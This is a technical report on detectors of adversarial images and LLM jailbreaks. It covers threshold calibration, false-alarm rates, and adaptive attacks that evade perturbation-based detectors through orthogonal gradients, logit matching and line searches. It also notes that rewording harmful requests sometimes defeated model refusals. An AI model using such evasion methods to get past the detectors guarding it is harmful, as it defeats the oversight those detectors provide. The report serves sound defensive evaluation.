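JailGuard flags an input if any two replies to its altered copies disagree, and the number of pairs grows from 28 with 8 copies to 496 with 32. In a test on 1,000 text prompts, increasing the copies from 2 to 32 raised the detection rate from 66% to 100%. But for most ways of altering the input, overall accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell, because more harmless prompts produced at least one unusual reply.

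Gradient Cuff lies between the two approaches because it squares the changes before adding them. If one random vector makes the model always refuse and the other nine have no effect, the norm is about 320. If each of the ten raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, the average change is the same but the norm is only about 101.

A search could also produce a graded score instead of a yes or no. The image detector A2D counts the steps an attack needs to change a label, and a jailbreak detector could count the attempts before the first refusal. A prompt that the model refuses on the second attempt is more suspicious than one it refuses on the 290th.

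### Access, queries and attacks tested

| Detector | Access needed | Model runs per prompt | Attacks in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | Token embeddings and replies | 10 or 110 | Suffixes, automated rewriting, encoding, translation |
| JailGuard | Replies only | 8 | Handwritten templates, automated rewriting, prompt injection, images |
| Embedding disruption | Token embeddings and replies | From 1 up to the search budget | Suffixes, automated rewriting, example-filled prompts, persuasive strategies |

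Despite its name, Gradient Cuff doesn't need the model's gradients, but the defender must be able to feed altered embeddings into the model. Customers who use a model through an online service usually can't do this. JailGuard suits them if they can tolerate its false alarms.

Lin and colleagues also adapted their method to models they could only query. They searched for disruptive noise on an open model, replaced each altered embedding with nearby words, and sent the resulting prompts to the target. Trying many replacements detected 71% of PAIR's jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and 83% on Gemini 2.5, compared with 33% and 27% for a single replacement. They give no false-alarm rates for this version, although each extra replacement is another chance for a harmless prompt to produce a refusal.

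The number of runs depends on the prompt as well as the detector. Embedding disruption needed 3 to 18 attempts on average to reach its full detection rate, depending on the model. A harmless prompt normally uses all the allowed attempts, because the search stops early only when it finds a refusal. Gradient Cuff likewise uses 110 runs on every prompt that passes its first step, including nearly all harmless ones. In a service with mostly honest users, the number of runs per prompt will therefore be close to the maximum for both detectors.

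The detection rates can't be used to rank the three methods. Hu and colleagues counted refusals of every attempted attack, including those that would have failed anyway, whereas the other two groups tested only successful ones. The models and attacks also differed. None of the results in this section shows how the detectors perform against prompts designed to evade them, which requires separate adaptive tests.

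## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms and cost

A detector's threshold determines how often it flags ordinary inputs as manipulated. A defender can choose the highest false-alarm rate they will accept and calculate the threshold from ordinary inputs, without examples of attacks.

### Calculating the threshold

Let β be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The defender collects n ordinary inputs that played no part in building the model or the detector, computes their sensitivity scores, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

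$$m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scores and a limit of 5%, m is 1,000 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 950th score. The detector flags any new input that scores higher.

The rule works because a new ordinary input's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking with the 999 calibration scores. It exceeds the 950th calibration score only if it takes one of the top 50 places, which has a probability of 50 / 1,000, or 5%. A trigger detector treats low scores as suspicious, so it flags anything below the 50th-lowest calibration score.

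*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the general method behind this rule. The rule holds for any score, including a useless one. A random score would have a false-alarm rate of 5% but would detect only 5% of attacks.

Scores with few possible values can make the detector stricter or laxer than intended. Suppose the score is the share of an image's ten perturbed copies whose label changes, and 93% of ordinary images score 0, 4% score 0.1 and 3% score higher. The threshold will usually be 0.1, and flagging only scores above it gives a false-alarm rate of 3%. Flagging scores equal to the threshold as well would raise the rate to 7%.

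The 5% limit is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have collected. For one set of 999, the long-run false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 50 and 950, so it falls between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95% of cases. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that an average limit doesn't protect a defender with an unlucky set, and develop stricter rules that hold with a chosen probability. For a single threshold, the Beta distribution gives a simple rule of this kind, which is to use the 961st score instead of the 950th. This keeps the rate below 5% with about 95% confidence and lowers the average rate to 3.9%.

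The rule requires more scores for a lower false alarm limit, with a minimum of 19 for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. At these minimums the threshold is the highest score, so one odd input can determine it. With 999 scores and a 0.1% limit, there is a 14% chance that the true false alarm rate is more than twice the limit.

### Exchangeability and what breaks it

The ranking argument assumes that the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent random samples from the same source meet this condition. Several common practices break it:

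- The defender calibrates on the model's training images. The model is usually more confident about these, so their scores are too low and the detector flags too many new images.
- The inputs come from another camera, language or period.
- The defender changes the number of copies, the strength of the noise or the model itself without recalculating the threshold.
- Many of the calibration inputs are near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, so 999 scores contain much less information than 999 separate scenes would.

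A defender can test the assumption by measuring the false-alarm rate on clean data collected later. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) does this for detectors of faulty data from a particle-physics experiment. It uses the same threshold rule with a 1% limit, but its calibration and test data were collected weeks apart, so it checks whether the limit holds.

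Attacks hidden in the calibration data usually make the threshold too lenient. Suppose 100 of the 999 inputs are attacks that outscore every ordinary input. The threshold, which is the 950th-lowest score, is then the 51st-lowest attack score, so about half of similar attacks will pass. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds this loss of detection in experiments. It also notes that false alarms can increase instead if the hidden outliers score lower than ordinary data. Strongly attacked images can do so when the perturbation is weak noise.

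A correct overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of inputs. If 90% of a camera's pictures are taken by day and 10% at night, false-alarm rates of 1% by day and 41% at night average 5%. The remedy Angelopoulos and Bates describe is to calculate a separate threshold for each group. This requires a calibration set for each group and a detector that can tell which group a new input belongs to.

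### Rare attacks and false alerts

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 1 in 1,000 is manipulated. A detector with a 90% detection rate catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 unmanipulated inputs. Only 900 of the 50,850 alerts, or 1.8%, are correct.

This share is the detector's precision. If π is the share of inputs that are manipulated, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

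$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than raising the detection rate. Perfect detection would raise precision only to 2.0%. With detection fixed at 90%, lower false-alarm rates give:

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
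| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

These figures are optimistic because a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. JailGuard's published rates of 86.1% detection and 13.8% false alarms would give a precision of 0.6% on this traffic.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports the same effect in another kind of detector, classifiers trained to recognise prompt injections. The best classifier's precision was 89.3% when one prompt in ten was an attack, but 7.0% when one in a thousand was.

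Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read logs of an AI agent's tool use. With attacks in 2% of sessions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision fell from 11.7% when the honest sessions in the test were all ordinary to 3.9% when they were all chosen to resemble attacks. A reported false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the honest inputs used to measure it.

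### Blocking, review and second checks

In the million-input example, blocking every flagged input would block more than 55 legitimate inputs for each attack stopped. That is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 55 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked input. This may be true for a door controlled by face recognition, where an honest visitor can try again or call a guard, but it is less likely for a general chatbot. More false alarms are tolerable if the response is milder, such as asking for another photograph.

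Human review would take about 850 hours at one minute per alert. A reviewer can't see the pixel changes in an adversarial image but can notice that its label is wrong. However, the model also mislabels some unmanipulated images, and these errors would look the same to the reviewer. The false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false, is about 98% here. Bates and colleagues suggest that a defender should control this rate when following up on alerts takes substantial resources.

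An automated second check only has to examine the 50,850 alerts. If it flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the honest inputs among them, 810 true and about 500 false alerts remain, and precision rises to 62%. The two checks together detect 81% of attacks.

This improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. An unmanipulated image near a decision boundary may be unstable under both noise and blur, so a second perturbation test could flag it again. If the second check flagged 20% of the unmanipulated inputs that had failed the first, precision would be only 7.5%. A check that uses other evidence, such as how unusual the image's internal representation is or what else the same account has submitted, is more likely to help.

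### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including many too high for any service to use. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore catch very different shares of manipulated inputs at usable false-alarm rates.

Suppose detector A gives 80% of attacks higher scores than any honest input, and scores the other 20% no differently from honest inputs. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. Detector B scores every attack above 90% of honest inputs but below the remaining 10%, so its AUROC is also 0.9. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, A detects about 80% of attacks and B detects none.

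A fair comparison reports each detector's detection rate at the same low false-alarm rate. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* does this by setting each detector's threshold so that exactly 1% of the clean test data exceeds it. This threshold is suitable only for comparison, because a deployed detector needs one chosen beforehand. The false-alarm rate at that preset threshold is therefore also worth reporting.

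A detection rate measured at a low false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of honest input in the test. Shire and Kim's best classifier had an AUROC of 0.998 and detected 98.4% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. But at its standard threshold, it flagged 31% of the honest prompts about security or instructions to AI systems that they had collected from public sources. About a third of the honest prompts in their wider stress test scored above 0.9 out of 1, so a slightly higher threshold would still have flagged them.

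### Honest images that look manipulated

A perturbation detector raises false alarms on unmanipulated inputs whose outputs are unstable for other reasons. For example, the predicted label flips easily for images with a small logit margin or a lot of camera noise.

The rate of such flips depends on both the perturbation and the kind of image. Kalita and Singh measured how often each of their six mild operators changed the label of an untampered image, using convolutional networks with a newly trained final layer. Four of the operators gave:

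| Operator | CIFAR-10 | Larger photographs (STL-10) | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 21.7% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| Blur | 9.1% | 2.2% | 14.9% |
| Noise | 6.1% | 1.8% | 21.9% |
| Brightness | 2.8% | 0.9% | 3.7% |

A detector that flagged any label change under these operators would have a false-alarm rate of at least 21.7% on CIFAR-10. The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to this risk. Brightening moved the CIFAR-10 images about twice as far as JPEG compression did but flipped far fewer labels. The two-degree rotation changed none of the retinal scans' labels, so running the model on the rotated copies wasted computation. Measuring flip rates on a few hundred clean images before deployment would identify operators that flip too many labels and operators that flip none.

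### Ambiguous questions and sensitive prompts

An ambiguous question can produce unstable answers because different wordings lead the model to different interpretations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, use this instability to detect ambiguity. They make small edits to the question, such as replacing a word with a synonym or "who's" with "who is", and measure how much the answers differ. Across three model families and four question sets, their detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.79.

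On 720 questions about photographs, one detector flagged 376 of the 540 ambiguous questions and 46 of the 180 unambiguous ones. None of the questions had been manipulated, so a manipulation detector with the same score and threshold would have raised 422 false alarms, a rate of 59%. Ordinary traffic contains fewer ambiguous questions, and a defender would choose a higher threshold, but the result shows that ambiguity can often trigger false alarms. Of the 46 unambiguous questions flagged, 22 were counting questions, which suggests that difficulty alone can make answers unstable.

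The choice of perturbation also matters. When Chen and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the questions instead, the answers to ambiguous questions disagreed less than they did without perturbation. They explain that the paraphrasing model tends to settle on one interpretation. This makes ambiguity harder to detect, but it might reduce false alarms in a jailbreak detector, though they did not test this.

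Vague instructions and hard tasks cause similar problems. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions and wrote ten variants of each, for 132,000 prompts including the originals. The variants included paraphrases, changes of style, typing errors, irrelevant background and added vagueness. One language model answered all the prompts, and another scored the answers from 1 to 100.

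Instructions with lower average scores also had more variable scores (R² = 0.70). On the fitted line, a standard deviation of 5 points across the eleven wordings corresponds to an average score of 88, and a standard deviation of 20 points to an average of 72. Part of this relationship probably arises because answers that average close to 100 have little room to vary. But making programming requests more specific, by adding technical terms and explicit directions, also reduced the standard deviation from 13.0 to 7.7 points.

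These results matter most for detectors that compare the content of replies, as JailGuard does, and less for those that only count refusals.

Refusals can also be unstable without an elaborate attack. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) reworded harmful requests that two models had refused 25 times each. One model gave at least a partial answer at least once for 27.7% of the requests, and the other did so for 31.8%.

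### How distribution shift moves the threshold

If the mix of ordinary inputs changes, the old threshold no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate. Suppose the scores of ordinary images follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is then about 0.36. If a noisier camera raises the mean to 0.30, 26% of ordinary images score above that threshold. If a better camera lowers the mean to 0.10, only 0.4% do, and the defender could lower the threshold to catch more attacks.

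Changes of subject can have effects this large. Shire and Kim tested a simple classifier based on word frequencies, which flagged 5.1% of honest prompts like those in its training data. At almost the same threshold, it flagged none of the honest medical texts and 25.2% of the honest legal texts. Abbasi and colleagues tested one of their detectors on types of task that were not in its training data, and its false-alarm rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. Both detectors are trained classifiers, and perturbation scores may shift by different amounts.

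A defender can often notice a shift without labelled data by tracking the share of inputs flagged. When attacks are rare, almost all alerts are false, so this share is close to the false-alarm rate. In the million-input example, this share is 5.085%. If it rises to 8%, either the honest traffic has changed or a large attack is under way, and checking a sample of the alerts can show which.

Resetting the threshold to restore the usual alert rate is faster but riskier than recalibrating it on a fresh sample that someone has checked. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions from each new type of task. This lowered one detector's average false-alarm rate to between 22% and 31%, but another detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. Automatic resets also let an attacker raise the threshold by sending many unstable inputs.

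### Counting model runs

A detector that makes K altered copies of each input must run the model K + 1 times, once for the original and once for each copy. Kalita and Singh use six operators, so their detector needs seven runs. The measured slowdown was larger, from 7.9 times for one network to 15.2 times for another. Preparing the copies also takes time, which probably matters more for a small, fast network. If classifying a million images normally takes 17 minutes, it would take 2.2 to 4.3 hours with the detector.

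When only 1 in 1,000 inputs is an attack, most of the extra model runs are spent checking unmanipulated inputs. Six extra runs on each of a million images add up to six million runs. If the detector catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks, that is about 6,700 extra runs per attack caught.

Each run takes more computation on a language model because the model has to generate a reply. JailGuard needs nine replies, including the final answer, and Gradient Cuff can need 110 before the model answers. A detector that looks only for refusals can often stop each reply after the first sentence, but one that compares content needs more of the text. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total computation.

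Running the full test only on low-confidence inputs would save many runs, but it would miss attacks that raise the model's confidence, because those inputs would not be tested.

### The no-flip certificate

Kalita and Singh also describe a certificate that identifies some stable images with a single run each. It uses their margin inequality, under which a label can flip only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the logit displacement.

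1. For each calibration image, run the model on the original and all six altered copies. Multiply the longest displacement by √2 and call the result R.
2. Sort the R values and take the one at position m, using the same formula as for the threshold. Call it q.
3. Run the model once on each new image, and certify the image if its margin is greater than q.

If a certified image would flip, its margin is above q but no greater than its own R, so R is also above q. For exchangeable images, R is above q with probability at most β. The calibration images don't need labels, because R depends only on the model's outputs.

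For example, if q is 6, an image with a margin of 7.5 receives a certificate, but one with a margin of 4 does not, even though it may be just as stable.

In 84 runs with β set to 5%, the method certified 23.2% of images on average. The share of all images that were certified and still flipped was 0.02% on average and 0.3% in the worst run, far below the 5% limit. The method is this conservative because it allows for the most disruptive of the six operators and a displacement in the worst possible direction.

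The method certified 63.5% of images for vision transformers on STL-10 but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where margins were small compared with the displacements. In the second case, the 5% guarantee adds no information, because it limits the share of all images that are both certified and unstable, and that share can't exceed 1.2% anyway.

On STL-10, skipping the altered copies for certified images would reduce the average number of runs from 7 to about 3.2. This would be reasonable for measuring the stability of ordinary images, but not for detecting attacks. An adversarial image is not exchangeable with the clean calibration images, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. An attack that makes the model very confident in the wrong label can also give the image a large enough margin to be certified.

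## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that ignored the detector. An adaptive attack has to fool the model and the detector at once. For a detector of adversarial images with threshold τ, the attacker needs an altered image x′ that meets three conditions:

$$f(x') \ne y, \qquad s(x') \le \tau, \qquad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

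Here f(x′) is the predicted label, y is the correct label and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Attackers usually combine the first two conditions into one objective, such as the model's error minus λ times the score, and increase it with gradient steps. The weight λ sets how much stability counts.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner distinguished three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the parameters too. A detector that resists only zero-knowledge attackers is secure only as long as attackers don't know it exists.

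### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, and a perfect-knowledge attacker defeated all of them. Five detectors made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. Six were also much less effective than their designers had believed when a zero-knowledge attacker used a stronger attack than those in the original tests.

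Two of the ten resemble the detectors in this report. One blurs the image by averaging each 3×3 block of pixels before classifying it. When the attacker ignored the blur, blurring removed the wrong label from 80% of the attacked images. But averaging is equivalent to adding a layer at the front of the network, so Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with that layer included. The changes they needed were no larger on average than those for the unprotected network.

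The other detector perturbs the network instead of the image. It switches off random parts of the network 30 times and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. It caught 95% of zero-knowledge attacks on CIFAR-10 and 75% on MNIST. It still caught 60% of the images from the first adaptive attack. The detector's score depends on probabilities whose scale can vary by orders of magnitude, so no single weight balanced the attack's two aims.

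Carlini and Wagner then changed the objective to finding an image that several fixed random versions of the network would all put in the same wrong category. If enough versions agree, a new random version will probably agree too, and the outputs will vary little. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed changes about 1.8 times as large on MNIST, where they were becoming noticeable, and about five times as large on CIFAR-10, where they remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

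An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly robust detector.

### Feature squeezing

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked feature squeezing, which compares the model's output before and after reducing an image's colour depth and smoothing it. They first looked for images that each squeezer alone would fail to repair. They found one for every image they tried in the four settings below. The figures are the average Euclidean length of the change:

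| Images and squeezer | No squeezer | With squeezer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1-bit colour | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| MNIST, 3×3 median filter | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10, 3-bit colour | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median filter | 0.214 | 0.205 |

Rounding colours made the attack harder, although the changes to the CIFAR-10 photographs were still imperceptible. Smoothing did not make it harder, and on digits a 5×5 median filter even reduced the necessary change to 0.612, probably because such heavy smoothing also damages the digit.

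Rounding has no useful gradient, so He and colleagues ran an ordinary attack, checked the rounded version of every intermediate image, and restarted from several random points. For smoothing, they included the filter in the model they attacked.

They then attacked the combined detector by searching for images that get the same wrong label with and without squeezing, which keeps the L1 distance below the threshold. They concluded that the combination was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. Feature squeezing relies on its two operators to catch different attacks, but an attacker who knows both can choose a change that neither removes.

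The attacker may not need to include the detector in the objective. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded the combined detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by using stronger settings of existing attacks, with little visible distortion in the images. This fits the flat-boundary example, in which an image pushed farther past the boundary keeps its wrong label when a detector perturbs it.

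### The log-odds test

By 2020, most papers that proposed a defence also reported an adaptive attack on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and got around all of them. One was the log-odds test, which flags an image if noise moves its logits too far towards another category.

Roth and colleagues had tried an attack that combined PGD with averaging over noise, and most of its images failed to get past their test. To find out why, Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's score into two parts. If y is the predicted category, i another category, z the logits and δ the noise, the score before standardisation is

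$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\right]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

The first part, s₁, is large if the prediction is fragile under noise, and the second, s₂, is large if the model is very confident about the original image. In the earlier example, "gibbon" led "panda" by 1.5 on the original image and by 0.6 on the noisy copies, so s₁ is −0.6, s₂ is 1.5 and the score is 0.9. If the lead on the noisy copies were 1.4, the score would be 0.1, which is the average for ordinary gibbon pictures.

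Standard attacks make either s₁ or s₂ abnormally large. Carlini-Wagner images have a high s₁ because they lie close to the decision boundary, while PGD images have a high s₂ because PGD keeps increasing the model's confidence. Averaging over noise lowers s₁ but doesn't stop s₂ from growing, which explains why Roth and colleagues' own attack did poorly.

Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attacked image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another category, such as a picture of a gibbon. The altered image therefore always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of these images with one source of noise and 10% with ten sources. Using ten sources worked less well because the additional comparisons created more chances of a false alarm, so the detector needed looser thresholds. When Tramèr and colleagues also made the logits match under noise, the detection rate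 fell to 0%, below the false-alarm rate. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) had independently presented a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?*.

The test relies on adversarial images reacting abnormally to noise, which was true of the attacks that Roth and colleagues had tried but is not true of all attacks. Matching logits is harder on an adversarially trained model, so this attack might fail there. Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the log-odds test would work on such a model.

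### The two-sided test

The test from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* requires an image to be stable under noise but easy to attack again. The paper's adaptive attack used an objective that summed four terms. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the term for fooling the classifier dominated the other three, so that the attack did little to optimize for evading the detector.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that the published code left out a standard step of PGD, the one that keeps only the sign of each gradient value. This weakened the attack. It also affected the detector, which uses the same code to count how many steps a new attack needs, and they thought the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

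Their own attack had two stages. They first made an adversarial image x′ that the model classified with high confidence. They then searched along the straight line between the original image x and x′:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

Suppose the original lies 1 unit on the correct side of a flat boundary and x′ lies 5 units past it. The image at α then lies 6α − 1 units past the boundary. Suppose also that each step of a new attack covers 0.1 units, and that the detector flags images that need more than 15 steps or whose label flips on more than 1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.25. A search by halving goes as follows:

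| α | Distance past the boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | Needs 20 steps, so it is too deep |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Flips on 2.3% of noisy copies, so it is too shallow |
| 0.375 | 1.25 | Passes both tests |

This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images on either dataset. The test had depended on an attacker being unable to place an image in the range between too shallow and too deep.

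### The test with two classifiers

Bryniarski and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked SID, which measures how much two classifiers disagree about an image. They observed that attacks with two aims often overshoot one at the expense of the other. To avoid this, they remove from one gradient the part that would interfere with the other aim. If g₁ is the direction that most increases the model's error and g₂ the direction that most increases the detector's score, the attack moves along

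$$g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

For example, if g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (1, 0), this direction is (0, 1). A small step along it still increases the model's error but barely changes the detector's score. Bryniarski and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with a 0% detection rate on four detectors, including SID. An attacker who knows about both of SID's classifiers can fit the image to both boundaries, whereas SID assumes the attacker fits it to only one.

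### Whether evasion has a price

Kalita and Singh ran an adaptive attack on their six-operator consistency score. The attack took 20 gradient steps on four CIFAR-10 networks to increase

$$\text{CE}(x', y) - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\text{CE}(T_k x', \hat y) + \big|c(T_k x') - c(x')\big|\Big]$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label. ŷ is the model's current label for x′, and c is its confidence. The first term rewards a wrong answer, and the rest penalises instability. With a budget of 4/255, the results were:

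| Weight on stability (λ) | Attack success rate | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

With a budget of 8/255, the success rates were 100%, 86% and 9%, and the AUROCs were 0.76, 0.67 and 0.05.

At λ = 5, attacked images were more stable than ordinary ones, but few of them fooled the model. One reading is that evading the detector makes an attack less likely to fool the model. Kalita and Singh say that an attacker using this objective can rarely do both. They did not test stronger objectives and do not claim that the detector is robust.

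The form of the objective gives a strong reason for that caution. Before the label changes, ŷ is still the correct label y. The altered copies are similar to x′, so their cross-entropy is similar too, and if we ignore the small confidence term, the objective is roughly

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{CE}(x', y)$$

With λ = 5, the objective is −4 times the cross-entropy, so the attack can increase it by making the model more confident in the correct answer. Raising the correct label's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the objective from about −0.42 to −0.04. The objective therefore favors staying on the correct side of the boundary when an attack starts there. The 6% success rate may reflect this flaw more than any real conflict between fooling the model and being stable.

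A better objective would reward getting the model to put both the image and its altered copies in a wrong category chosen in advance, so that the two aims don't conflict. Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that an attack with a fixed target is sometimes easier to formulate. The attacker could also fool the model first and then reduce the score, as Carlini and Wagner did with one of the ten detectors they tested.

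The detection figures are also hard to interpret, because they include attacked images that did not fool the model. If p is the success rate, the AUROC is an average over successful and failed attacks:

$$A = p\,A_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{fail}}$$

At λ = 1, the overall AUROC of 0.67 equals 0.7 × A_success + 0.3 × A_fail, where A_success and A_fail are the AUROCs for successful and failed attacks. Since A_fail lies between 0 and 1, A_success could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.96. At λ = 5, successful attacks make up so little of the total that their AUROC could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The table therefore doesn't show how many images both fooled the model and passed the detector.

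An attacker sometimes has to make larger changes to an input to evade a detector, as with colour reduction and random networks. But smoothing did not force larger changes in He and colleagues' tests, so a defender has to measure this effect for each detector.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Here a detector means a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε on an image x with label y if it meets two conditions:

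- It accepts x and labels it y.
- It either rejects or labels as y every image within distance ε of x.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. The theorem states that if a detector is robust at distance ε on some share of images, there is a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share.

The classifier works as follows on an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered:

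1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return the label of x′. If there is none, return a random label.

To prove the theorem, take an image x on which the detector is robust, and suppose an attacker moves it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search in step 2 must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Whatever image x′ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

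$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector accepts x′, which is within ε of x, so its label must also be y. The classifier is therefore correct in both cases. Its accuracy on unaltered images is at least as high as the detector's, because it returns the same label whenever the detector accepts.

The argument resembles one about error-correcting codes. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, it can correct about half as many by finding the nearest valid message.

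The classifier is impractical because step 2 requires searching a region with thousands of dimensions, but it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers today, so a claim that implies such a classifier should be surprising even if the classifier is slow.

He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose it wrongly accepted x̂, an altered image within ε of the original x. Every image within ε/2 of x̂ would then have the same wrong label, including the point halfway between x and x̂. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier would not be robust at ε/2 on x.

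This second detector is a perturbation test that tries every possible small change. It would reject nearly every image on an ordinary network, because nearly every image there has an adversarial neighbour. Practical detectors avoid this by trying only a few mild or random changes, so an adaptive attacker can look for manipulated inputs that those changes don't expose.

### What the reduction implies for published claims

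The reduction lets a reader compare a detector's claimed accuracy with that of known robust classifiers. If a CIFAR-10 detector had 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255, a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 would also exist. The best comparable classifier in Tramèr's paper had about 79%.

Papers on detectors rarely report robust accuracy, but Tramèr estimates a lower bound from the usual figures:

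$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false alarms} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{ordinary errors})$$

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector with 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% ordinary errors, for changes of length up to 4. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a bound of 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% robust accuracy at length 2.

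Tramèr examined the claims for 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. For example, the ImageNet results for feature squeezing implied a classifier with at least 67% robust accuracy, when the best known classifier had 54%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against attacks that weren't adapted to them, which probably explains why the implied robustness was so high.

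A claim that passes this check may still be false. The log-odds test's claim implied at least 66%, well below the best classifier's 79%, so it looked plausible, but adaptive attacks broke the test completely.

The reduction also leaves several possibilities open:

- A detector may handle changes twice as large as a classifier can. Methods with mathematical guarantees show roughly this pattern. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and one detector has 37% at 8/255.
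- Someone may find a way to use more computation to make classifiers more robust. A detector could then be robust without contradicting anything.
- The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not.
- A detector can still catch attackers who don't know about it or can't run a strong attack. The theorem concerns the worst change within the budget.

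### A test protocol

The failures above suggest the following procedure.

1. Fix the detector first. Set the threshold on ordinary inputs, then state what the attacker knows and how much they may change. The main test should assume that they know everything except the random numbers the detector will draw.
2. Attack the whole pipeline, including every perturbation operator and the final threshold. Start with one simple objective, and check that improving it always brings the attacker closer to success. Kalita and Singh's objective at λ = 5 fails this check. Tramèr and colleagues warn against reusing an attack designed for another defence without adapting it.
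3. Account for randomness. If the detector adds random noise, average the attack's gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Also state how often an attacker may submit the same input. If a detector catches an image 90% of the time and each draw is independent, the image passes at least once in ten submissions with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.
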